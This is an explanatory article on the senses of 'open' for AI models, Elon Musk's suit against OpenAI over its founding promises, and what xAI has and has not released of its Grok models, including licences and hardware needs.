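# Elon Musk on open-sourcing AI models, and xAI's Grok releases

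## What it means to open an AI model

Elon Musk co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015 and has since accused it of abandoning the openness in its name. His own AI company, xAI, makes the Grok chatbot and the models behind it. It has released two older Grok models for anyone to download but offers its newer ones only as a service. Whether Musk's accusation is fair, and whether xAI meets the standard he applies to OpenAI, depends first on what "open" means for an AI model. The people in this dispute use the word to mean at least four things.

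### The parts of a model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. To make one, a developer gathers training data, such as web pages, books and computer code. The training code runs this text through a large network of adjustable numbers, compares each prediction with the piece of text that followed, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the developer stops and keeps the numbers, called weights, which are the whole result of the training. Using the weights requires a second, much shorter program, the inference code, which loads them and performs the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer. In a chatbot, the company also places written instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation to set the chatbot's name, tone and rules.

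A developer can publish or withhold each of these parts separately.

| Part published | What an outsider can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the code to run them | Run the model on private hardware, examine its internal workings, alter it | Learning what data went into it, or rebuilding it from scratch |
| Code to run the model, without weights | See how the network is laid out | Getting any answer from the model |
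| Training code | Study the method and apply it to other data | Reproducing the model without the data and the computing power |
| Training data | Search it for private information, copyrighted works or test questions; train other models on it | Having the finished model without paying for a training run |
| System prompt | Read the rules the company sets for its chatbot | Running the model, or confirming that the published text is the one in use |

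The weights matter most in practice, because anyone who downloads them can use the model without paying to train it. But they are nearly unreadable. Nobody can open the file and see which books the model was trained on, so people who want to scrutinize a model rather than use it tend to ask for the training data.

A developer trains a model in stages and can publish the weights from any of them. The first long run yields a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, then turns the base model into one that holds a conversation and declines certain requests. Musk's company released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 under its newer name, SpaceXAI. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes the usual order of a long run on text, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning,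 engineers refine the model with sample prompts and ready-made answers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For Grok 4.6, the company used the preceding model, Grok 4.5, to regenerate these answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, at a small fraction of what it cost to train. A hospital might adapt the model to its own records, while someone else might train it to stop refusing requests.

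Hardware limits who can run an open model. Many large models, including the first published Grok, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some blocks of the weights are used for each piece of text. This saves computation, but the machine still needs enough memory to hold the whole model. The biggest models require a rack of specialised chips rather than a laptop. Permission to download a model therefore does not ensure the ability to run it, although a university or a small company can rent the machines.

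### Four senses of "open"

In its loosest sense, openness means that everyone shares in the benefits of the technology. A laboratory could achieve this without publishing any code, by offering a free chatbot, providing cheap medicines that its models helped discover, or paying out some of its profits. This definition gives no way to check whether a laboratory is open, because it doesn't specify how large a share people should get, or when.

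A second, more academic kind of openness is publishing research, including the design of the network, the experiments and the failures. Specialists elsewhere can then repeat the work at their own expense, but the public doesn't get a model it can run.

A model has open weights if anyone can download them, even if the licence restricts their use or the developer discloses nothing about the data. Open source, in the strict sense, also requires the freedom to use, study, change and share the system, and the materials needed to exercise those freedoms.

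None of these implies the others. A company can release weights without a paper explaining them, publish a detailed paper without releasing weights, or do neither and still offer its product for free. Much of the dispute over OpenAI's founding is about which of these things its founders promised.

"Open source" is the only one of the four terms with a formal definition, which comes from ordinary software. A programmer writes source code, a machine translates it into a program, and anyone with the source code and permission can change the program. AI models don't fit this scheme well because nobody writes the weights. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* explains that a standard for AI had to cover training data, several kinds of software, weights and documentation. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, worked on the problem for two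 years and released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024) reports that the definition carries over the four freedoms from software and lists the components a developer must provide. To call weights open source under this definition, a developer must also supply the code that produced them and what the definition calls "data information".

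"Data information" is a compromise, and the most disputed part of the definition. A developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not publish the data itself. According to All Things Open, the description must include a list of all the publicly available training data and another of the data that a third party could supply. The same account says the drafters did not require publication because it could push developers into breaking copyright law and would exclude any model built on private material such as medical records. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a stricter rule would have left open-source AI a tiny niche. The organisation acknowledges that its rule does not guarantee full reproducibility, and it leaves others free to demand more.

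The copyright argument is strong, but the concession is still larger than it looks, because even a careful description does not let an outsider check whether a particular document was in the data. A skilled person also cannot build an equivalent of a medical model without medical records. The Open Source Initiative responds to this last point that users can apply the published methods to their own confidential data. That works for a hospital, but it is much less help to an independent researcher who has no such data.

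The other side was just as likely to complain. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* lists Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineering team among the definition's supporters. It predicts that the definition will annoy companies, most obviously Meta, that call their models open source but keep the training data to themselves. Under the definition, such models are only open-weight. Musk often says "open source" when the accurate term is "open weights", as is common across the industry.

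A licence sets out what other people may do with a work. Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, allows commercial use, changes and redistribution, while some companies write their own licences that forbid particular uses. The Open Source Initiative does not require any one legal mechanism for weights, and accepts that they may be free "by their nature", without a licence. A model is not open source if either its licence restricts use or its developer does not disclose information about the data.

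### Why nobody can take weights back

Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. People use the model through an app, and programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Because every request passes through the company's servers, the company can record, filter or refuse it, or close the account that sent it. The company can also suddenly change the model or retire it.

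In August 2026, the month in which SpaceX acquired the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. It later extended the access without naming an end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The tool also works with several open-weight models, and the developers of those models can't end its access in this way, because if one hosting company refuses service, another can load the same model file.

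A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. A copy works exactly as well as the original and never needs to contact the developer. Deleting the original page stops new downloads from that page, but people who already have copies can keep using them and pass them on. The developer does not learn who runs the model or what for, and has no account to block. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. The licence still has some force against an identifiable company with something to lose, but it has very little against anonymous users and is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

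A company that withholds its weights today, by contrast, can still publish them next year. This difference is a good reason to wait when nobody yet knows what harm a model could do. It is a weaker reason never to publish, because as a model ages, it adds less to what people can already get elsewhere.

Many users want the same permanence that worries people about misuse. A scientist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A business cannot lose access to it, and a law firm can work on confidential papers without sending them to anyone. Hosted access provides these benefits only through a contract, which the company may decline to renew.

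These arguments do not currently apply to the most capable models, because their makers have not published them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that rates models on an index combining nine tests, scored the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 in late October 2026. The best models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, below Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model than Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights.

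### Musk, OpenAI and xAI

Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. Musk left its board in February 2018 and founded xAI as a competitor in 2023. SpaceX absorbed xAI in 2026, and the business became SpaceXAI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that Musk said in October that he would change the name again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had urged people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The name xAI is still widely used.

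Grok's position among the leading models changed quickly in the second half of 2026. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Claude models. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) treated the result as a return to the top rank and quoted Musk's prediction that the next version would "exceed all current models". That version, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September. Five weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places on Artificial Analysis' revised, harder index, and a Google model was sixth. Grok 4.7 did better on some kinds of work than it did overall. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that it finished ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the new leader of the overall index, in a test of long office tasks.

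By 18 November the top three models were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to the ranking published with Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Asked on 10 November whether his next release, Grok 4.8, could beat Claude Opus 5.5, Musk replied that it could not and suggested that Grok 5 might in another two or three months, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). When that report was published on 7 December, several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing and Grok 5, which Musk had planned for the first quarter of the year, had not been released.

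## Musk's charge that OpenAI abandoned openness

Since at least September 2020, when OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 language model, Musk has accused the company of closing itself off. Two days after the licence was announced, he posted that it seemed "like the opposite of open", according to Piedmont Exedra. In February 2023 he called OpenAI a "closed source, maximum-profit company" effectively controlled by Microsoft, and a year later he sued OpenAI.

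Musk argues that OpenAI's founders promised to open their technology and that he gave them about $38 million because of that promise. In his view, OpenAI then closed its models to make money, betraying both him and the public that the charity existed to serve.

Musk's charge depends mostly on what the founders promised. If they promised to publish everything, his own emails count heavily against him, because he repeatedly approved plans to publish less. If they promised to withhold technology only when releasing it would be dangerous, he has a reasonable case, which no court has decided.

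### What OpenAI put in writing

Musk's *Complaint* (2024), filed in San Francisco that February, calls the alleged promise the "Founding Agreement". Musk says that in 2015 he, Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, agreed to create a nonprofit laboratory to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. AGI means AI that can handle as wide a variety of tasks as a person can. It would be "open-source, balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and the laboratory could not keep secrets "for proprietary commercial reasons". Musk produced no signed contract of that name, and relied instead on emails, OpenAI's launch announcement and its certificate of incorporation.

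Even on Musk's account, OpenAI could withhold a model it considered dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its design, and under the alleged agreement this was a breach only if the motive was commercial. Musk alleged that the motive was primarily commercial, but he did so "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when their client has no first-hand knowledge.

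He also dated the breach to 2023, which is odd given his 2020 post about the Microsoft licence. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, but the complaint treats the model as consistent with the agreement, on the ground that OpenAI described it in a detailed paper and others could build similar ones. This implies that publishing research was enough to keep the promise, whereas Musk's post implied that it was not.

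The most formal evidence is the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, includes the certificate's full text, which says the new corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This is a real commitment, and Musk was right to put it at the centre of his case, but it is looser than the agreement he alleged. "Seek to" commits OpenAI to an effort, and "when applicable" lets somebody, presumably the board, judge when that effort is called for. The sentence does not limit the exceptions to cases involving safety.

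Musk has better evidence in OpenAI's September 2016 application for tax exemption, which told the US tax authority that sharing research was central to OpenAI's mission. OpenAI said it would regularly publish results and "share software it has developed with the world under open source software licenses", according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It added that it had no intention of helping to make products for sale. It did not qualify these statements with "when applicable" or make an exception for danger. A charity may change its plans, and Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer for nonprofits, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had reported its changes on its annual tax returns, as the rules require. But the application shows that OpenAI made broader promises of openness to the government than its founders made to one another.

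### What Musk agreed to in the emails

The lawsuit made public years of private correspondence, including a plan for the laboratory that Altman sent Musk on 24 June 2015. Under the plan, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and a board of five would decide unclear cases. Altman wrote that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all." Musk's lawyers later quoted the email and his reply in the complaint as evidence of the Founding Agreement, but they omitted the sentence about open-sourcing, which was the only one in the email on that subject and left the matter to later discussion.

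That November, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in a December post defending itself against the lawsuit. Musk did not object to the bylaw, but he did object to the proposed corporate structure and suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Still, openness was plainly part of what attracted him. In his draft for the launch announcement, he wrote that the underlying philosophy was "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible".

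The most damaging exchange for Musk took place on 2 January 2016, after a correspondent sent him an essay on the dangers of open-sourcing AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the essay in a message to Musk, Altman and Brockman. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. Sutskever concluded that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

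OpenAI (2024) made this exchange its main evidence on openness in a March post, arguing that Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The post's quotation leaves out the parenthesis that follows, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The omitted words are awkward for OpenAI because they suggest that its early openness was partly a way to hire researchers. But they don't help Musk much, because he agreed to them too.

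A one-word reply is weak evidence of a considered view, but Musk agreed again in March. A fact checker from Wired had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research, and Brockman sent Musk a draft answer. Brockman wrote that giving it away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would give away the benefits in all cases. Musk replied, "Sounds good."

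Earlier arguments to Musk for withholding technology had concerned safety. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who was then running AI work at Tesla, gave him a competitive one. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google, and that continuing to do research in the open might help Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". He thus endorsed, without reservation, a message that treated openness as a competitive handicap, though he may not have been thinking of the passage on open research, since the rest of his comment was about Tesla and money. Karpathy's argument was much closer than the safety arguments to the commercial reasoning that Musk later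 said the founders had ruled out.

In April 2018, after Musk had left the board, Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles. It included a prediction that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Musk answered, "Sounds fine." Musk's complaint cites this draft as a reaffirmation of the Founding Agreement and quotes several lines from it, but omits the prediction about reduced publishing.

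The emails matter more because Musk made all of his donations after agreeing that OpenAI need not share its science as AI came closer, although he had offered to fund the project the previous November and may have felt bound by that offer. OpenAI received its first assets on 7 January 2016, five days after his "Yup", according to its California registration. His complaint puts his donations at more than $44 million in total, including over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017, while the figure at trial was $38 million. Sam Teller, his former chief of staff, testified that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse.

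Musk created another difficulty for himself by alleging that GPT-4 was already AGI. He had a legal reason for this, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI. But if GPT-4 was AGI, it was the kind of system Sutskever had told him OpenAI would not share.

Together, the emails refute the claim that OpenAI promised Musk it would publish everything, but they do not show that he accepted secrecy for the sake of profit. Karpathy's message comes closest, but it was about keeping up with Google, not enriching anybody.

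### Safety or profit

The remaining dispute is over why OpenAI stopped publishing. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of such large models as reasons for withholding the model's design and training methods. It did not say how much weight each carried. OpenAI also removed the open-source language from its certificate of incorporation at some point after its founding. In closing arguments at the trial, OpenAI's side said openness would have accelerated its competitors' progress, according to KTVU.

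This explanation fits either motive, because a company that fears losing customers and a laboratory that fears a race in which careless developers copy its methods will both want to slow rivals down. The second fear was roughly Sutskever's in 2016. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside because a laboratory's strongest model is usually both its most dangerous and its most valuable. Internal discussions of the decision to keep GPT-4 secret would be better evidence than anything in the founding emails. Still, OpenAI publicly named competition as a reason, which gives Musk's allegation more support than he had when he made it on information and belief.

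OpenAI also says in its defence that it spreads the benefits of AI by offering a free version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. This argument relies on the loosest sense of "open". It matches what Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in 2016, but not what OpenAI told the tax authority that year. A free chatbot also does not let anyone study or alter the model.

OpenAI also disputes Musk's right to complain about profit. In its December 2024 post, it says he agreed in 2017 that the laboratory needed a for-profit company, registered one that September, and demanded majority ownership and control. Musk's complaint describes the end of the same negotiation, when he told the others to leave and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Both accounts can be true, because Musk may have been willing to accept a company he controlled but unwilling to donate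 to one he did not. That would make him a less sympathetic accuser, but it would not explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed.

In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course by publishing the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but it did not publish their training data. Two days later it launched GPT-5, its new leading model, only as a hosted service.

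Since then it has been inaccurate to call OpenAI simply closed. However, the release does not resolve the complaint about GPT-4, and it provides little evidence of motive. OpenAI released weaker models and kept its best ones private, which either a cautious laboratory or a profit-seeking company would do. Musk announced the same week that xAI would open-source Grok 2, and he did not drop the lawsuit.

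### The trial

Musk withdrew his first suit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. When the case reached a jury in Oakland in late April 2026, he was suing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft for aiding the breach. Openness was no longer the main legal question. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, a return to nonprofit status and the removal of Altman and Brockman (Reuters, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'*, 2026).

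Both sides nevertheless argued about open source from the first day. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the defendants had stolen "a charity whose mission was the safe, open development of artificial intelligence". He said a 2022 deal with Microsoft had violated every commitment OpenAI had made, and that OpenAI was no longer open source. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that there was no record of any promise to Musk that it would remain a nonprofit forever or open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Savitt was right as far as the emails go, but OpenAI could have made Musk a substantial promise without promising to open-source everything.

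Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk testified he had wanted an "open-source nonprofit", the opposite of Google. On cross-examination, Savitt took him through the emails, including the one that said "Yup". According to The Verge's *An "ongoing conversation" around open source*, Savitt also asked whether xAI had opened its own advanced versions of Grok, and Musk answered, "No, but it will."

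Savitt also pointed to emails in which the other founders discussed making the technology closed-source at some point, or making money from it, and asked why Musk had not realised where OpenAI was heading. Musk answered that Altman and others had assured him it would remain a nonprofit. This explains why he might have tolerated talk of profit, but not why he accepted talk of secrecy, because a nonprofit can keep its research secret. He gave a more relevant answer when Microsoft's lawyer showed him his 2020 post about "the opposite of open". He said he had meant it at the time, but Altman had then reassured him that OpenAI was still on mission and was free to release its technology to the public. If Altman said that, Musk had some reason to go on expecting releases despite the earlier emails, although being free to release the technology did not commit OpenAI to doing so.

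In her closing argument, another OpenAI lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked why Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit if he really believed that AGI had to come from a nonprofit, open-source organisation. Musk had already given part of his answer on the stand, when Savitt asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI. "I did," he said. "I created OpenAI." Eddy's question is a fair test of Musk's sincerity, and perhaps of what he understood the founders to have agreed, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its word.

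The nine jurors took about two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form and did not rule on the allegations.

In late 2022, Musk texted Altman that Microsoft's $10 billion investment was a "bait and switch", and Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", according to Emirates 24/7. But Musk had publicly called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft" in September 2020. In court, that earlier post was evidence that he had waited too long, because Microsoft argued that any claim he knew about before November 2021 had expired. The post is still useful to him in a debate about good faith, because it shows that he objected years before he had a competing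 company.

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the judge suggested that he would have a hard time and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". When Musk should have sued is a question of fact, which appeals courts are reluctant to reopen. Musk was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but he went too far in adding that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, because the jury had not found that they stole anything.

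## What xAI has released and what it has held back

xAI has published the weights of two models, Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Grok 2.5 came with a more restrictive licence than Grok-1, and the release of Grok 3's weights is long overdue. In court, OpenAI's lawyer held Musk to his own standard by asking whether xAI had opened its advanced models.

### Grok-1

On 11 March 2024, less than two weeks after first suing OpenAI, Musk said that xAI would open Grok. It did so on 17 March, according to The Verge's *xAI open sources Grok*. The model, Grok-1, has 314 billion parameters, or weights. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes it as a raw base model from a training run that ended in October 2023, not fine-tuned for dialogue or any other task. The Verge reported that these weights power the chatbot on X, Musk's social network. But the chatbot's users were talking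 to a tuned version, which xAI kept, so anyone who wanted a working chatbot had to tune the released model themselves.

xAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence and supplied code for running the model, but no training code and no account of the training data.

Grok-1 is a mixture of experts. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, it uses two of its eight experts, or about 79 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the full set of weights takes up about 314 gigabytes (GB). The quarter in use would fit on a single large graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, but the next token may need a different pair of experts, so the machine has to keep all eight loaded. Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, put the requirement at eight GPUs with 80 GB each. The best gaming cards at the time had 24 GB.

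Asif and colleagues, engineers at the Vector Institute in Toronto, also tested Grok-1, but on only three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with four options per question. xAI had written the model's code to be correct rather than fast, and it ran too slowly for them to test more. They showed each model five solved examples first. In high school mathematics, Grok-1 scored 39.6%, just ahead of the 38.5% scored by Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral won in college mathematics, by 46% to 41%, and in global facts, by 51% to 44%. Each of those two subjects has only 100 questions, so Mixtral led by just five and seven answers. Even so, Grok-1 was the largest language model anyone had made public, nearly seven times Mixtral's size, and should have won easily.

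The engineers then gave the model prompts designed to provoke offensive text and had software rate the results for toxicity. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, close to Mixtral's 0.378 but well above GPT-4's 0.222. The engineers suggested that Grok-1's score might be intentional, because xAI advertised Grok as having a rebellious streak. That seems unlikely, because the published Grok-1 had neither the fine-tuning nor the system prompt that gave the chatbot its personality. The lack of fine-tuning also makes the comparison with GPT-4 uneven, because OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 to avoid such text.

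### Grok 2.5 and its licence

On 23 August 2025 Musk posted that Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", was now open source, according to Dataconomy. xAI had launched Grok 4 the month before, so the model was two generations old. It is listed as Grok 2 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

According to xAI's *Grok 2* page, the download consists of 42 files totalling about 500 GB, and the model needs eight GPUs with more than 40 GB of memory each. Eight 40 GB GPUs hold only 320 GB, but the weights fit because the launch command compresses each one to about one byte as the model loads. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* gives the size as 268 billion parameters, which at one byte each comes to about 34 GB per GPU.

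xAI released Grok-1 only as a base model and Grok 2.5 only as a tuned chatbot model, which can answer questions as soon as it is running. Researchers therefore can't compare the base and tuned versions of either model to see what the tuning changed.

The Grok 2.5 licence, last updated on 4 November (xAI, 2025), allows commercial use by anyone who follows xAI's acceptable use policy, which requires users to obey the law, harm nobody, respect guardrails and not mislead. This version has no revenue limit, so a large corporation has the same rights as a start-up. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* correctly said that commercial users had to follow xAI's guidelines, but Beebom called the licence non-commercial.

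The other conditions are stricter. xAI can revoke the licence, whereas Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display the words "Powered by xAI". A user who breaks the terms must delete every copy. A user who joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a copyright or patent also loses the licence, unless the other side sued first. For example, a newspaper could not use Grok 2.5 while suing xAI for training the model on its articles.

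Ha (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5* that Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer, described the licence as "custom with some anti-competitive terms". Kellogg was probably referring to its ban on using the model, or anything it generates, to train or improve other general-purpose AI models. Users may still fine-tune Grok 2.5 itself. The ban matters because developers often build a small, cheap model by training it on the answers of a large one. A university laboratory could not do this with Grok 2.5, even if it planned to give the new model away.

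The licence contradicts itself on whether Grok's outputs may be used to train other models. xAI bans this, but two clauses later it says it places no restrictions on "any use, modification, or sharing of any outputs", which plainly includes training. Such training may therefore be allowed, but a cautious lawyer would advise a client to obey the ban, so the contradiction mostly benefits xAI.

Such bans are common, and OpenAI forbids its customers to build competing models from what its systems generate. But Musk is in a poor position to impose one. He testified at the trial that xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models, according to *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot*, and added, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI." Validating a model means checking its work, which is less than training it on a rival's answers. But if xAI trained its models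 on OpenAI's answers, it did something its own licence forbids others to do with xAI's models.

Neither release is open source in the strict sense. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) entry lists only the model's final weights as available. It reports that there is no information about the training data, no training code and no paper, and that the model page gives only instructions for use. It also notes that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise the licence. Grok-1 has a recognised licence but still falls short on training data and training code. xAI's second release was therefore less open than its first. Earlier in the month that Grok 2.5 came out, OpenAI, which Musk was suing for being closed, had released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a more permissive licence than Grok 2.5's.

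### Promises and deliveries

At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk described a general policy of open-sourcing each version of Grok once the next was fully out. The policy lets xAI decide what counts as a version and when the next one is fully out, so Musk's promises about particular models are easier to check.

| Model | Promise | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 11 March 2024 | Published 17 March 2024 | None |
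| Grok 2.5 | Early August 2025 | Published 23 August 2025 | A week or two at most |
| Grok 3 | 23 August 2025, for "about 6 months" later; repeated in February 2026 | Still missing in July 2026; no release reported since | More than nine months by early December 2026 |
| Grok 4.2 base model | By the end of 2026 | No release reported by early December 2026 | Not yet due |

Musk has kept his promises to open-source a model when he made them shortly before the release, but he did not keep the one he made half a year ahead. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* notes that he had announced the Grok 2.5 release earlier the same month.

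On 8 February 2026, about two weeks before Grok 3 was due, someone asked Musk on X whether xAI would make the model openly available, and he answered "Yes", without qualification. This only repeated his earlier pledge, although TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) said it fulfilled the pledge. At the trial on 30 April, according to The Verge, he said of the advanced versions of Grok, "No, but it will", this time without giving a date.

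The evidence from July that xAI had not released Grok 3 is weak. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarises a Reddit discussion in which users complained that the model had not appeared. But a release would have been hard to miss, since anyone could have downloaded the model and the technology press had covered both earlier releases. Grok 3 is now almost 22 months old, much older than either published model was when xAI released it.

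For now, people can use the newer models only as a service from the company, which has called itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026) since 27 October. The next test is whether it releases the Grok 4.2 base model on time. If it does, that model will be much more recent than Grok 3 but, like Grok-1, will lack the tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot.

### Why Grok Build is not an open Grok

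In July 2026, the company published the source code of Grok Build, a programming tool that runs on a programmer's computer and connects it to a language model. The tool collects the relevant files, sends them to the model, reads the reply and carries out the actions specified in it, such as editing a file or running a test. The published code covers these steps, the screen display and the system for adding extensions, according to IT之家's *上传用户代码事件后，马斯克宣布开源Grok Build编程AI智能体工具* (2026). It does not include the language model's weights.

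This is ordinary open-source software under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, counted 844,530 lines of code, of which only around 3% came from outside the company. SpaceXAI said people could now run the tool entirely on their own machines "with your own inference", meaning with a model they supply themselves. They could use Grok 2.5 if they had eight suitable GPUs, but not Grok 4.6.

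A later name change makes it clearer that the tool and the model are separate. Constantin (2026) reported on 3 December that SpaceX now also uses the name Grok Build for Cursor, which will keep running OpenAI's models under a new agreement between the two companies (*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

The company open-sourced the original Grok Build during a privacy scandal. A researcher had discovered that the tool was copying users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage, including old versions that could contain deleted passwords. In one test, the model needed 192 kilobytes of data and the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). Turning off the setting that let the company use the data to improve its models did not stop the uploads. On 14 July Musk promised to delete the data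 and to publish the code after a security audit, and the company published the code the next day.

Publishing the code did help outsiders check the company's claims. They found the upload function still in the code, disabled by a built-in error, and 虎嗅网 reported that the company could in theory switch it back on without updating the program on users' computers. But outsiders could not confirm that the company had deleted the data already on its servers, because source code cannot show that.

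*Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Musk also pledged that month to open X's entire code. xAI had already published the Grok-powered algorithm that selects posts for users' feeds in January. The code and the algorithm are useful to people who want to know how X treats them, but neither lets anyone run or study a Grok language model, so they do not count towards the promise about Grok 3.

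### Old models and Musk's own standard

Critics complain that xAI opens a model only when it is no longer worth much. By August 2025 there were better open models than Grok 2.5, and Beebom named the Chinese families Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as the leaders. A year later, Hugging Face counted 7,813 downloads of Grok 2.5 in a month and only seven fine-tuned versions. None of the hosting companies connected to the site offered it, so most people without eight large GPUs had no easy way to try it.

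Supporters say that open release makes AI more transparent and helps smaller companies and universities compete, according to *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* (Alomar, 2025). The point about smaller companies is weak here, since they need a good model they can afford to run, and Grok 2.5 was neither good nor affordable. Researchers have more to gain. Millions of people could use Grok on X in 2024, and a political scientist can use the published weights to study how it tended to answer questions about that year's American election. The replies would not match exactly, because the chatbot on X also had a system prompt and could look up recent posts. The model's age hardly matters for this kind of work. The lack of information about its training data is a bigger problem, because nobody can trace a slanted answer to its source without that information. xAI could publish it without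 giving competitors anything current.

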